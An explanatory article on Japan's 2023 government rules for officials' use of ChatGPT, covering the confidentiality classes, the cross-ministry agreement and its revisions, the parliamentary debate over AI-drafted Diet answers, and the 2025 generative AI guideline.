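# Japan's Digital Agency and the 2023 government response to ChatGPT

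## The Digital Agency and the rules on confidential information

In spring 2023 Japan's ministries had to decide whether their officials could use ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI had released the previous November. An official who asks it to shorten a memo or draft a letter sends the text to a foreign company's servers, under that company's terms. The ministries therefore also had to decide what material officials could type in and who had to approve it. On 8 May 2023 they adopted a short cross-ministry agreement, which they revised that September and replaced with a longer guideline in May 2025.

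A board of senior officials chaired by Japan's Digital Agency reached the agreement. The agreement's central rule came from the government's general cybersecurity standards. Both the board and the rule existed before ChatGPT.

### The Digital Agency

The Digital Agency oversees the Japanese state's information systems and leads its digital policy. The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the founding law in May 2021, and the Agency opened on 1 September of that year. Much of the motive came from the pandemic, when the government moved applications for relief online and many of the new procedures failed. Kitayama (2021), in *Marking the Founding of the Digitalisation Committee*, a newsletter piece for Tokyo's tax accountants, described officials who printed out the online applications for one cash benefit and checked them by reading them through together.

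A fragmented administration lay behind such episodes. Each ministry had built its own network and business systems, which made it hard to work across ministries, as the Agency explained in its progress report *Achieving a Safe, Secure, and Resilient Digital Infrastructure*. The Agency responded with a shared office system for the whole government, but by April 2023 this had reached only the headquarters of the agriculture ministry and a few smaller bodies, and most ministries still ran their own systems.

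Article 4 of the Agency's founding law, the *Act on the Establishment of the Digital Agency* (2021, available in English in the Japanese Law Translation database), gives it the power to supervise the projects through which national bodies build and run their information systems. The Agency also makes a single budget request for these projects, then either carries them out itself or passes the funds to a ministry with a plan to follow. This budget power does not cover systems that concern national security.

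Article 8 also lets the digital minister send a formal recommendation to the head of another ministry, who "must fully respect" it. That is weaker than a duty to obey, but the minister can demand a report on what the ministry did in response and can ask the prime minister to intervene.

The prime minister formally heads the Agency, but the digital minister runs it from day to day. In 2023 that was Kono Taro, a former foreign and defence minister. Below the minister, the Chief Officer supervises the Agency's departments. Cybersecurity lies largely outside the Agency's coordinating role because the Act excludes the promotion of major cybersecurity policies, which belongs to a different part of the Cabinet. The Agency therefore led the response to ChatGPT without being responsible for the security rules on which that response was based.

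### The Executive Board and its authority

The same Act places a committee of ministers, the Council for the Promotion of a Digital Society, inside the Agency. The prime minister chairs it, the chief cabinet secretary and the digital minister are vice-chairs, and every other minister is a member. Its job is to advance digital policy and coordinate the ministries.

Officials do the detailed work in the Executive Board. The Agency's chart of *The New Promotion Structure* (2021) shows the Board directly beneath the Council and chaired by the Agency's Chief Officer. The prime minister, as head of the Council, created the Board on 6 September 2021. A draft amendment from that December, *On Convening the Executive Board* (2021), lists 25 members besides the chair and vice-chair. Most are heads of ministerial secretariats or officials of similar rank, and they come from bodies including the finance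 ministry, the National Police Agency and the Imperial Household Agency.

The Digital Agency handles the Board's secretarial work. Under the draft *Operating Rules of the Executive Board* (2021), the chair calls the meetings, and the Agency afterwards publishes the papers and an account of the discussion.

This Board's decisions are not laws, and the Act gives it no power to issue orders. Ministries follow its decisions for practical reasons. The head of a ministry's secretariat controls much of its internal administration, so the people who adopt a rule at the Board are largely the people who apply it in their ministries. Their ministers sit on the Council above the Board. The Agency also supervises the ministries' system projects and holds much of the money for them, which discourages open defiance.

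The guideline that later replaced the agreement makes this arrangement explicit. The revised edition of the Agency's *Guideline on the Procurement and Use of Generative AI* (2026) is labelled "Normative" on its cover, which means ministries must follow its rules. Like the agreement, it is a decision of the Executive Board, and the Agency uses its supervisory power under Article 4 to check the ministries' AI projects.

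Four other bodies had a part in the events of 2023:

- The Cabinet Secretariat's cybersecurity centre, which has since become the National Cybersecurity Office, writes the guidance on the government's security rules and had a seat on the Board.
- The Personal Information Protection Commission, the regulator for personal data, had a seat there too.
- The AI Strategy Team, a group of officials from several ministries under an aide to the prime minister, first met on 24 April 2023 to coordinate AI policy.
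- The AI Strategy Council brings together experts from outside the government to advise on AI policy.

### The Common Standards and the three classes

The Common Standards are the cybersecurity rules that bind all Japanese government bodies. The Cybersecurity Strategic Headquarters, a Cabinet body, issues them. The cybersecurity centre explains them in a companion volume of several hundred pages, *Guidelines for Formulating Countermeasure Standards* (2021). The edition in force in spring 2023 dated from July 2021, with some amendments from December 2022.

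Officials seldom deal with the Common Standards directly, because each ministry writes its own security policy to satisfy them. For many of the requirements, the cybersecurity centre gives model measures, and a ministry must adopt these or something at least as strong. Auditors independent of the office under review then check whether the ministry's policy meets the Common Standards and whether staff follow it. Because ministries have some freedom in how they meet the standards, two of them could treat the same chatbot differently without either breaking a rule.

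The policy an official follows depends mainly on how sensitive the information is. The Common Standards grade information separately for confidentiality, accuracy and availability. Only the three confidentiality grades matter for ChatGPT. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Class | Test | Everyday example | Confidential information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The document needs handling as a secret document under the government's rules on records | A negotiating position for treaty talks, marked secret | Yes |
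| 2 | The ministry could probably refuse to release the information under the disclosure law, but it is not class 3 | A list of benefit applicants with their addresses | Yes |
| 1 | The information probably contains nothing that the ministry could withhold | A press release or a published white paper | No |

Confidential information (*yō-kimitsu jōhō*) means classes 2 and 3 together, so it covers much more than state secrets. The boundary between classes 1 and 2 follows the 1999 information disclosure law, which lets ministries withhold information such as personal details, business secrets and some internal deliberations. Many ordinary office documents fall into these categories.

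To decide whether a document belongs in class 2, the official who creates it has to guess how the ministry would respond if a citizen asked to see it. The Cabinet Secretariat's diagram *How Documents Containing Secret Information Relate to Each Other* includes a note that ministries judge each request when it arrives, so a document in class 2 may turn out to be open to the public.

The classes were well established by the time chatbots appeared. A slide in the centre's *Outline of the Government Standards* (2007) shows a document marked "confidentiality 2" and "no copying".

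Two of the handling rules affect what an official can paste into a chatbot. A new document takes the confidentiality class of its source material, so a summary of a class 2 report starts as class 2. An official who removes the sensitive content, such as names, can have the rest reclassified, but must first consult whoever set the original class or that person's superior.

The cybersecurity centre also warns officials against marking harmless material as confidential, which adds needless protection and slows down their work. Overcautious labels matter more now that chatbots are available, because they also prevent officials from entering the material into a public chatbot.

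### Standard-terms services and individual contracts

The rules depend on how a ministry obtains a service as well as on the class of the information. A standard-terms service is one that a company offers to the general public on fixed terms. A ministry that signs up usually cannot negotiate special security measures or special treatment of its data, so it generally cannot make the service meet the requirements for confidential information. The centre's guidelines therefore bar officials, in principle, from putting confidential information into such a service.

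This rule appears in a section of the guidelines that covers outside services in general, not AI specifically. The section's examples include search engines, online translation, maps, social networks and web meetings. The rule applied equally to an official who pasted a class 2 document into a free translation site in 2021 and one who pasted it into ChatGPT in 2023. The next edition of the Common Standards, from 2023, keeps the rule but replaces the term "external services" with "cloud services". The Executive Board attached an extract from that edition to its draft of the revised *Agreement on the Business Use of Generative AI such as ChatGPT* (2023), and the extract does not mention AI.

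Staff may enter Class 1 information into a standard-terms service only with approval. The ministry first decides which kinds of work its staff may use such services for. An official who wants to use one reads its terms, judges whether the risks are acceptable, and submits an application stating the provider, the purpose, the class of the information, the period and the intended users. A designated officer approves or refuses the application and keeps a record. Because a separate application for every search engine would be impractical, the ministry can also check a popular service once and tell all staff that they may use it for material that is not confidential.

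Approval may look excessive for information that the ministry would release anyway. The centre justifies it with a list of risks that remain even then:

- The provider may be free to use whatever it stores, and can infer from the queries what the government is interested in.
- Where the servers are abroad, local law applies, and a foreign government may inspect or seize the data.
- The provider can change its terms without notice, and the ministry cannot be sure that deleted data is gone.
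- The public may take the government's use of a service as a sign that the service is safe.

The first two fit a foreign chatbot closely. Officials' questions can reveal which policies a ministry is considering, even if every document they paste in is public. The approval procedure is also a way to keep track of use. The guidelines describe the problem of "shadow IT", services that staff use without telling their organisation, which therefore cannot monitor them.

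When a ministry buys a service under its own individual contract, it can set conditions that make it possible to use the service with confidential information. For cloud services, the centre requires security at the level of ISMAP, the government's assessment scheme for cloud providers, which publishes a list of services that have passed. For other outside services, the guidelines call for terms that bar the provider from using the data for its own purposes and require it to disclose where it operates and who owns it, and to agree on how to handle a security breach. Depending on the sensitivity of the information, the ministry may also require audits, or specify the governing law and where the data must stay. Class 3 information needs safeguards beyond the usual ones for cloud services.

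Foreign providers pose a further difficulty for personal data, because the centre's guidance on outsourcing advises ministries to keep it in places where only Japanese law applies. A ministry can secure this by contract if the provider agrees, but a user of a public website has no way to request it.

The rules classify a service by its terms of supply, not its technology. Officials can use the same language model through a public website or through a cloud provider under contract, but only a contract can allow them to enter confidential information. In the agreement, the Executive Board treated ChatGPT, as OpenAI then offered it, as a standard-terms service. Officials therefore could not enter class 2 or class 3 information, and each ministry had to decide whether to approve the chatbot for other information.

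## The debate over ChatGPT in government, March to June 2023

The ministries' existing security rules covered what officials could type into a public chatbot, but not which tasks they should give it. In spring 2023, politicians debating this question focused mainly on whether officials should use ChatGPT to draft Diet answers, the texts that ministers read out in reply to questions in parliament. Officials had good reason to want help with this work, but critics objected to a machine writing public statements of the government's position.

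### How officials write Diet answers

Lawmakers submit their questions in advance, and most ministers read their replies from prepared text, according to Time's report on ChatGPT's first use in the Diet. The *Survey of Work Relating to the Diet* (Cabinet Bureau of Personnel Affairs, 2016) describes how each question passes from a central desk in the ministry's secretariat to the lead division of the relevant bureau, and then to the division that writes the answer. Staff may have to stay on standby until all the questions have arrived and the ministry has decided who will answer each one.

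The questions often arrive late. In 1999 the main parties agreed that lawmakers should normally give notice by noon two days before a session. According to a memo on question deadlines by the Constitutional Democratic Party (2025), an opposition party, the parties replaced this in 2014 with a promise to give notice promptly, because committees often scheduled meetings only the day before. Officials may also need to ask a lawmaker what a question means before starting the reply.

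The Bureau measured the effect in its *Survey of Work in Response to the Diet* (2023), which covered committee sessions from 14 November to 10 December 2022. On average, officials could not start on the last answer for a session until 19:54 the evening before, and they finished the full set at 2:56 in the morning. According to a group of civil servants campaigning for better working conditions, only about 6% of questions that autumn arrived after 18:00 the evening before a session. In its *Proposals for Making Diet Work More Efficient* (2023), the group nevertheless named night work for the Diet as a major reason why young officials were resigning.

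A drafting tool could shorten the seven hours between starting work on the last answers and finishing them, but it would not make lawmakers send their questions sooner. The civil servants' proposals dealt mostly with that earlier stage. They wanted committees to set their dates earlier and lawmakers to stop sending questions by fax.

Drafting parliamentary answers looks well suited to a language model, because much of the job is finding what the government has said before and repeating it consistently. Officials often work from past questions and answers, which are hard to find by keyword because the wording varies. The Digital Agency's *Investigation and Analysis of Parliamentary Answers* (2026) explains this problem when it introduces a later AI tool for the purpose.

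### The exchange of 29 March

On 29 March 2023 a lower-house committee was debating a bill to revise Japan's Covid-19 policy. Nakatani Kazuma, a Constitutional Democrat, told Prime Minister Kishida Fumio that he had asked ChatGPT what it would ask the prime minister if it were a member of the house, and had based his questions on the response. Nakatani said that nobody had used AI to question a prime minister in the Diet before, according to Science Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Debuts in Japanese Parliament* (2023).

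One question was whether Kishida thought he had listened enough to local governments and health workers about the bill, and how they were responding to it. Kishida, replying from a text that officials had helped to prepare, said the bill responded to requests from the national associations of governors and mayors, and from medical bodies such as those for doctors, nurses and hospitals. Nakatani then presented ChatGPT's answer to the same question, that the government was "working to sufficiently reflect the opinions of local governments and healthcare professionals".

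*AI programs like ChatGPT to be on G-7 agenda in Hiroshima* (Sim, 2023) quotes Nakatani calling the chatbot's answer "more sincere and focused". It also quotes Kishida, who drew laughter when he countered that his own was "more specific in naming the people involved". Kishida also accepted that AI could help officials use more information.

The exchange is weak evidence about ChatGPT's ability to draft Diet answers, because Nakatani picked the example and a general assurance could satisfy the question. A columnist for Tokyo Weekender found the two replies equally boring. VOA's *Writer, Adviser, Poet, Bot* (2023), which also covered the Diet exchange, quoted David Karpf, a political communication scholar at George Washington University, who described ChatGPT as a "cliche generator" and added that "most of what we do in politics is also cliche generation".

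Kishida's defence was better than the laughter suggests, because he named the organisations. A journalist or an opposition member could ring the mayors' association and ask whether the government had really met its requests. ChatGPT's answer contained nothing they could check. Sim notes that the chatbot then had no information from recent years, so unless Nakatani supplied the details, its answer could not have been based on whom the government had consulted on a 2023 bill. The assurance that Nakatani called sincere was of a sort that such answers usually contain.

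### The ruling party and the ministers

The governing Liberal Democratic Party was already working on its own proposals. A project team under the lawmaker Taira Masaaki had held hearings on AI since February, and a draft of its *AI White Paper* (2023) is dated 30 March, the day after the exchange. The draft urged the government to start several pilot projects at once and gave drafting Diet answers as its first example. It grouped this with help on legal drafting, statistics and minutes, as work that must stay consistent with material the government already holds.

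Taira's team cited a shrinking workforce and tight public finances as reasons for the government to use AI. It also wanted the state to be an early customer, so that local governments and companies would take the risk of trying AI too. The draft's chapter on government use does not discuss confidential information or who would check AI-written text before a minister read it out, though the draft warns elsewhere that language models can produce "plausible lies". The party completed the paper in April, and the summary of the final version still has a chapter on thorough use of AI in administration.

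The government was more cautious at first. Kono, the digital minister, had sounded hopeful in the first week of April, according to Newshub's *OpenAI CEO considers opening office in Japan as its government eyes adoption* (2023). On 10 April Chief Cabinet Secretary Matsuno Hirokazu, the government's main spokesman, said Japan would consider adopting tools such as ChatGPT to reduce officials' workload if it could resolve the concerns over privacy and cybersecurity. He spoke shortly before Kishida met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and after Italy had temporarily banned the chatbot, according to the Inquirer's *Japan eyes government AI adoption as OpenAI CEO mulls opening office* (2023).

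The economy minister, Nishimura Yasutoshi, went further at a press briefing the next day, 11 April, arguing for active use of ChatGPT, including for Diet answers. By 21 April he had toned this down, saying that AI could be a powerful aid, "but it is the job of humans to come up with the final answers". The Japan News' *ChatGPT raises host of issues over extent of usage* (2023) contrasts this remark with his earlier enthusiasm. METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023), the economy ministry's record of that day, shows that he listed privacy, copyright and leaks of confidential information as concerns about generative AI in general.

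The debate did not slow the government's preparations. The AI Strategy Team discussed the ministries' planned uses on 24 April, and the cross-ministry agreement followed on 8 May. By Sim's count, at least six cabinet ministers had publicly promoted the use of ChatGPT by mid-May, including those for health, agriculture and science.

On 26 May the outside experts of the AI Strategy Council published their *Tentative Summary of Issues on AI* (2023). They described government offices as a likely showcase for generative AI and wanted them to set an example for companies and local authorities. They named the leak of confidential information as the main risk. They reported that several ministries were running trials with public information only, while the AI Strategy Team checked how the leading providers handled data. They listed paperwork, administrative procedures and replies to public enquiries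 as uses for government. The Council did not mention answers to Diet questions, which the party's draft had listed first among its examples.

The Council also pointed out that such checks are limited because a customer may be unable to confirm that a provider follows its published data rules. The experts thought that chatbot queries may reveal more about a user's interests than search terms do. A provider's promise is therefore useful to a ministry but leaves some risk.

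### Tottori's ban and Yokosuka's trial

Local governments faced the same choice, and two of them made opposite decisions. On 20 April, Governor Hirai Shinji of Tottori, a rural prefecture in western Japan, announced that his staff were in principle not allowed to use ChatGPT. The prefecture had blocked it on office computers. Hirai said that if machine-generated words became the prefecture's policy and its answers to the assembly, "we'll have abandoned democracy". He wanted staff to gather information for themselves.

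Yokosuka, a port city south of Tokyo, began a city-wide trial of ChatGPT on the same day. The city used settings that stopped outside parties from reusing what staff entered, and it forbade staff to enter confidential or personal information. It planned to run the trial for about a month, then work out the problems before adopting the system formally. When public relations staff asked ChatGPT for slogans to promote welfare work in the city bulletin, it produced suggestions in about 30 seconds.

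Hirai's argument does not justify his whole ban. An official who asks ChatGPT for a slogan is not answering the assembly, and it is hard to see how the slogan would weaken democracy. Yokosuka's rules, on the other hand, did not address Hirai's concern. Both conditions that The Japan News reported are about data, and staff could have met them while using ChatGPT to write the mayor's answers to the city council. Fujioka, a city in Gunma Prefecture, openly planned something close to this. In a trial due to begin in May, it would explore whether ChatGPT could help form policy and prepare answers to council members.

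### Leaks, errors and authorship

Critics and ministers tended to discuss three worries together, although each needs a different remedy. Matsuno's condition was about leaks. Kono warned about errors, saying in a May interview that ChatGPT had identified him as the prime minister. "You need to be careful," he added, according to the South China Morning Post's *He's the guy pushing Japan to embrace AI*. Hirai objected to a public body giving answers that were not its own.

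The existing security rules dealt with leaks, but they were awkward to apply to Diet answers. An official who drafts an answer only from the records of earlier debates reveals little, because those records are already public and the answer itself becomes public within hours. But the briefing papers behind an answer may well be confidential, and a useful draft often depends on them. Without an individual contract, officials would have to leave those papers out and accept a weaker draft.

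Someone who knows the subject needs to check ChatGPT's drafts for errors. This matters more for a Diet answer than for a slogan, because lawmakers may rely on the answer when they vote. In spring 2023, for example, officials prepared an answer on a bill to protect freelancers, who could lose that protection if they employed staff. The answer explained that a hired worker would count as an employee only if they worked at least 20 hours a week in a job expected to last at least 31 days. A fluent draft with the wrong threshold could have misled the committee about who would benefit from the law. Checking for such mistakes takes up some of the time that the tool was meant to save.

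The worry about authorship would remain even if a chatbot were perfectly secure and never made a mistake. Hirai stated it only briefly, but a fuller argument supports it. An assembly questions the executive to find out what it intends and why, and to hold it to its reply. That works only if someone in the executive has thought about the question and can defend the answer under further questioning. If an official passes on a machine's words, there may be nobody who holds the view they express. Hirai's insistence that staff collect their own information fits this argument, since that is how an office comes to understand its subject.

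Yamamoto Tatsuhiko, a professor at Keio University, extended the concern to the Diet itself. "AI could effectively take over legislative power," he told the Yomiuri newspaper. On 29 March, ChatGPT had provided both a lawmaker's question and a possible government reply. If both sides routinely used it this way, the debate on a bill would consist largely of text that neither had thought through. Members would still pass the laws, but with little of the deliberation that is supposed to inform their votes.

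Ministers already read out answers that officials have drafted, often on subjects the ministers know only slightly, and few people say that this abandons democracy. This partly supports using ChatGPT for drafting, because it shows that a minister can take responsibility for a text without having written it. But the officials who draft an answer know what the ministry has decided and whom it has consulted. They work under the minister and can explain the wording if a lawmaker questions it. A chatbot can do none of this unless officials provide the information, and it bears no responsibility for the result. The disagreement is therefore about whether officials merely record a decision when they draft an answer or also make part of it.

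### Whether a human final answer is enough

Nishimura's statement of 21 April was the closest the government came to answering this objection. It does not address leaks, because an official has already sent the information to the provider by the time anyone approves an answer. Approval helps with errors if the person who approves the text also checks it.

Nishimura's statement leaves authorship largely unclear. In the loosest sense, humans already give every final answer, because a minister has to deliver it. An official could paste a question into ChatGPT, correct a name and send the text up the chain, and the final answer would still count as human, but Hirai's objection would remain. In a stricter sense, officials would decide what the government wants to say and why, then use the chatbot to help with the wording, which would meet most of his objection. Nishimura did not say which he meant,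 who should review a draft, or whether the Diet should know that a machine had helped.

Officials' working conditions make it more likely that they would use AI drafts without a full review. They wanted AI to draft answers because they were finishing work at three in the morning, when they are least able to question a draft that reads well. Skipping full reviews would save a ministry more time, but it would have the drawback Hirai described.

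Kono came closer to the stricter version in June. He told the news agency Jiji, in an interview carried by Arab News on 22 June (*Generative AI use by govt staff has "big benefit"*, 2023), that AI might be able to draft the statements ministers read out in the Diet, though the drafts would probably be "very moderate and boring". He thought the important task was "to decide how deep such statements should go". Officials who spent less time on routine drafting could spend more on deciding whether a minister should go beyond the safe minimum, which would make debates livelier.

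This is a better answer to Hirai than Nishimura's because it says which part of the work humans should keep. It also fits what happened on 29 March, when ChatGPT offered a general assurance and Kishida's officials supplied the names. But it relies on two assumptions that nobody had tested by June 2023. The first is that officials can separate the routine part of an answer from the part that requires judgement, even though choosing a cautious phrase is often the judgement. The second is that ministries would use the time they saved to think harder about the answers, rather than just to send exhausted staff home earlier or cover for those who had resigned. Kono wanted to use AI to improve the quality of debate as well as to reduce the workload. In April 2026, a later digital minister, Matsumoto Hisashi, cited a shortage of staff when he announced that the government would use AI to help draft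 Diet answers, according to *Japan Govt to Use AI to Help Draft Parliamentary Responses*.

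## The cross-ministry agreement of 2023 and its revisions

Officials settled the basic rule for ChatGPT while ministers were still arguing about Diet answers. The AI Strategy Team held its first meeting on 24 April 2023. The meeting lasted 25 minutes, and the minutes list 17 people. Murai Hideki, the prime minister's aide who led the team, met with officials from the Cabinet Office, the Digital Agency, the cybersecurity centre, the Personal Information Protection Commission and the ministries for communications, education and the economy. They discussed precautions for using ChatGPT, the ministries' plans for it, and preparations for a G7 meeting of digital ministers.

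The team confirmed that ministries would handle generative AI under the government's existing security rules. This meant keeping confidential information out of chatbots and limiting what staff could use them for, according to a Jiji report, *Japan govt starts discussing use of generative AI* (Arab News, 2023). Murai asked every government body to respond quickly, warning that "we could see unexpected things happening one after another".

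The team left the wording to the Executive Board. The minutes don't record why, but the difference in membership probably explains it. Only a few ministries belonged to the team, and the agriculture ministry, which had already decided to use ChatGPT, had nobody at the meeting. The Board included the heads of ministerial secretariats, who would have to apply the rule.

The Board adopted the agreement by written decision on 8 May. The agreement was the only item, according to the Digital Agency's page on *The 8th Meeting for the Promotion of a Digital Society Executive Meeting* (2023). The Board revised it on 15 September, also by written decision, as the page on *The 10th Council for the Promotion of a Digital Society Executive Board* (2023) shows.

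The ban on confidential information thus goes back to the April meeting. The May text also seems to have required ministries to report more of their uses to the AI Strategy Team, because the September edition drops that requirement for some uses. The rules below are those of the September edition. They appear in the Board's draft of that edition and, almost word for word, in the *Agreement on the Business Use of Generative AI such as ChatGPT (Edition 2.1)* (Executive Board, 2025).

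### Public chatbots

The agreement treats standard-terms services and individually contracted services separately. ChatGPT, as OpenAI then offered it, was a standard-terms service. For such services, the Board restated the rules in the Common Standards, which prohibit the use of confidential information and require prior approval for anything else.

The Board's main addition was to require each ministry to inform its officials that ChatGPT counted as a standard-terms service and that both rules applied to it. Many officials may not have realised that a website open to everyone came under the rules for cloud services.

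The Board also warned that "shadow IT" made leaks of confidential information more likely. An official who used ChatGPT without approval, even for a press release, broke the ministry's rules. The agreement set no penalty for such use and gave ministries no way to detect it.

The problem of staff using AI without permission outlasted the agreement. At a meeting in September 2025, a member of a government advisory board suggested considering guardrails for such staff, according to the Digital Agency's summary, *First Advanced AI Utilization Advisory Board*. The secretariat replied that the government should give staff at all ministries the latest stable, easy-to-use models. That would probably work better than a warning, because officials with a good approved tool have less reason to use a public one.

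### Contracted services and class 2 information

A ministry could put some class 2 information into a service that it bought under its own contract. The cloud security rules in the Common Standards still applied, and the Board added six conditions:

- The service must make clear that it uses generative AI.
- The ministry must settle who is responsible when someone reuses the output.
- At first, only limited groups such as national or local officials may use the service.
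- The ministry must assess the risks from the training data, from the prompts that users might enter, and from the effect of the output on society.
- The ministry must log prompts and outputs and have a way to collect feedback from users.
- If members of the public take part, the ministry must tell them that the service is on trial and obtain their consent.

The ministry then recorded on a use plan that it had met the conditions and sent the plan to the AI Strategy Team. If the team consented, the ministry still had to approve the use under its own rules. The service could then handle only "some" class 2 information, after an appropriate risk analysis, and class 3 information remained excluded. The Board did not define which class 2 information qualified or what the analysis should contain.

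The Board's draft of the September edition includes a blank use plan. The ministry enters the service and its provider, the purpose, the class of information, the period, the users, and how it will deal with risks specific to generative AI. It then answers yes or no to each of the six conditions, and there is a space for comments. A ministry could complete the form without attaching evidence, so the strength of the check depended on what the team asked afterwards.

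Ministries no longer had to report to the team when they used a public chatbot or a contracted service with non-confidential information, though both uses still needed the ministry's own approval. The Board justified the change on the grounds that each ministry already managed these risks under its security policy. The change saved paperwork, but it did not fit well with the agreement's stated aim that ministries should work together to understand how generative AI was being used, because the team would no longer hear about what were probably the most common uses.

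### One official, two documents

An official might want help shortening a published manual and improving a Diet answer that the minister has not yet delivered. The manual is class 1, but the draft answer is probably class 2 because the ministry could withhold it as part of its internal deliberations.

| | Published manual | Unpublished draft Diet answer |
|---|---|---|
| Public ChatGPT | Allowed with the ministry's approval; no report to the AI Strategy Team | Not allowed |
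| Contracted service | Allowed with the ministry's approval; no report to the AI Strategy Team | Possible if the ministry has met the six conditions, obtained the team's consent and approved the use after a risk analysis |

The official cannot avoid the ban by pasting a summary of the draft into ChatGPT, because the summary starts in the same class as the draft. But with approval, the official can ask ChatGPT to summarise earlier debates from the public record. Once the minister has read out the drafted answer, there is little reason to keep its text in class 2.

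The official using the contracted service does not need the team's consent for each answer, since the use plan covers a service, a purpose and a group of users over a period. The stated purpose matters because a plan that mentions only translation would not obviously cover Diet answers.

The agreement does not mention Diet answers. Each ministry decided which work its staff could use AI for, so the Board did not settle the politicians' dispute.

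### What the agreement covered and left out

The Board banned this use for the same reason given in the Common Standards, which is that a ministry usually cannot negotiate standard terms. This reasoning does not depend on how well ChatGPT works or on whether OpenAI trains its models on what users type. Officials could therefore apply the rule without understanding the technology, and it did not need rewriting whenever a provider released a new model.

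The rule's drawback is that it treats all public services alike. A chatbot that deletes every prompt falls under the same ban as one that keeps them all for training. This is defensible because a provider that can change its terms without notice can also stop deleting prompts. But the rule did not help ministries choose between public services for material that was not confidential.

A more serious gap is that the rules for public chatbots include no instruction for officials to check the output for errors. They do not cover copyright either, although the agreement's opening paragraph mentions it as a concern.

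Some prefectures went further than the agreement. Chiba Prefecture's guideline of 19 June 2023 let staff use AI output only in internal documents. Kanagawa Prefecture, in its guideline on generative AI, told staff to check the output carefully and gave the example of an answer that put the prefecture's population at about 90 million instead of about 9.23 million. Ministries could add similar rules, but the agreement did not require them to.

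The conditions for contracted services partly addressed output, through logs, user feedback and the rule on responsibility. But they appear on the use plan under a heading about confidential information, and a ministry that used the same service only with public material did not have to report that it had met them. The safeguards on output therefore depended on how sensitive the input was, which has little to do with the harm an error can cause. If a chatbot misstates the income limit for a benefit, the harm to applicants is the same whether the official pasted in a public manual or a confidential one.

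In the Board's defence, officials wrote this short security agreement in two weeks and said they would revise it as needed. It addressed the risk of leaks quickly. The danger was that an official who had followed it might think nothing else needed checking.

### The privacy regulator's notice

On 2 June 2023, less than a month after the Board adopted the agreement, the Personal Information Protection Commission issued a notice on the use of generative AI services. One part required government bodies to limit the personal information they entered in prompts to the minimum necessary for the purpose for which they held it. Before entering it, they also had to check that the provider would not use it for machine learning. If the provider used it for anything other than producing the response, the government body might be breaking the privacy law.

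The Board considered how the ministry had obtained the service, while the Commission considered what the provider did with the data. A public chatbot with training switched off might pass the Commission's test, but officials still could not give it a list of benefit applicants, which was class 2 information. A contract that allowed a ministry to enter class 2 information would not be enough for personal data if the provider could train on it. The notice also mattered for personal details that a ministry had already published, which might be class 1.

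The Commission had warned OpenAI itself the day before. It told the company not to collect sensitive personal information, such as medical histories, without consent, and to remove as much of it as possible from data gathered for training. OpenAI also had to explain in Japanese what it used personal information for. The Commission said it might take further action if it found new problems.

### DeepSeek and edition 2.1

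The agreement did not distinguish between providers by country. This began to matter in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot that drew worldwide attention. On 1 February Taira Masaaki, who had led the ruling party's AI project team in 2023 and was now digital minister, said the issue was whether the service properly protected personal information. *Taiwan Followed by Japan Issues Deepfake Warning* (Asia Business Daily) reported his remarks as a request that officials not use it.

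Two days later the Personal Information Protection Commission pointed out that DeepSeek stored users' data on servers in China, where Chinese law applied. Hiroshima University's *Notice Concerning Generated AI such as DeepSeek, etc* passed the Commission's statement on to staff and students and referred them to a notice that the Executive Board's secretariat had sent to ministries on 6 February.

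The secretariat's notice closed a gap between two sets of rules. Ministries ask the cybersecurity centre for advice on supplier risks when they buy important IT systems, but this check did not apply to free chatbots because there was no purchase. The notice required ministries to consider the same risks even when they were not buying anything, and to seek the centre's advice before deciding. The officer who normally approved standard-terms services could no longer decide alone, although this was not an outright ban.

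On 25 March the Board adopted edition 2.1 of the agreement. Under this edition, ministries sent their use plans to the executive committee of a new council of ministries on AI strategy instead of the AI Strategy Team. The government had set up the council the previous December. The Board made no other substantive changes, and the edition lasted two months.

### The 2025 guideline

The Board adopted the agreement's replacement on 27 May 2025, again in writing. The Digital Agency had drafted it with the economy and communications ministries, according to the agency's page on *The Guideline for Japanese Governments' Procurements and Utilizations of Generative AI* (2025). The guideline's original text describes it as a further development of the agreement and applies it in the agreement's place. A footnote in the revised edition of 12 June 2026 confirms that the government abolished the agreement.

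The rule on standard-terms services remains, though its wording is slightly looser than in 2023. Officials still need approval to use these services, and "in principle" they cannot enter confidential information. The phrase "in principle" is in the Common Standards but was not in the agreement's version of the ban. The guideline's model rules for staff now explain the exception, which requires permission from the ministry's information security officer.

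For contracted cloud services that handle confidential information, ministries should in principle choose from the government's list of approved providers. They must also follow the guideline's own measures, because approval of a cloud provider's security does not show that an AI model's answers are reliable. The guideline does not cover systems that handle secret documents or sensitive security information.

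#### Who decides

Each ministry now has a chief AI officer, a senior official who may also be its head of digital affairs. This officer keeps track of the ministry's AI systems, writes the rules for staff, arranges training and makes the final decision on whether a use is high risk. The same officer also has to promote the use of AI.

An advisory board of outside experts and officials supports the ministries, with the Digital Agency as its secretariat. The chief AI officers send the board a list of their ministries' systems about once a quarter. These lists restore much of the overview that the government gave up in September 2023, when it stopped requiring reports on uses without confidential information.

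Ministries must also tell the advisory board about any project likely to be high risk. The board can assess the project and suggest ways to reduce the risk, but the guideline does not give it a veto. In 2023 a ministry needed the AI Strategy Team's consent before it could use class 2 information. Now the ministry decides for itself after hearing advice, although the Digital Agency still reviews AI projects as part of its general supervision.

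#### The test for high risk

Since the 2026 revision, the chief AI officer has assessed a planned use with three questions:

1. Could an error in the output have serious consequences, for example for people's rights, their safety or a company's business?
2. Who will use the system: the general public, outside users who can judge its answers, or officials?
3. Will someone judge whether the output is appropriate before using it?

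Under the guideline, for example, a system that answers emails automatically is high risk because no official checks the replies, even if only one ministry uses it and an error would not have serious consequences. A search tool that directs registered users to suitable public services is low risk when the users can judge the results. The questions are a guide, and the chief AI officer is supposed to consider the whole case.

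A tool for Diet answers would probably be low risk if the answers are routine and an official reviews them. It might be high risk if the answers are in a sensitive policy area, even with a review, because the first question covers such areas.

The original 2025 test had a fourth question, on whether the system would store or learn from class 2 or personal information. In September 2025 a Digital Agency paper for the advisory board asked whether the test needed revising now that AI systems handling class 2 information were becoming common. A member welcomed the increase in such use at the board's third meeting, according to the Digital Agency's *The 3rd Advanced AI Utilization Advisory Board*. The revised test omits the question. Security rules still protect confidential information, but its presence, which was the deciding factor in the second edition of the agreement, no longer helps decide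 which projects go to the advisory board.

#### Checking the output

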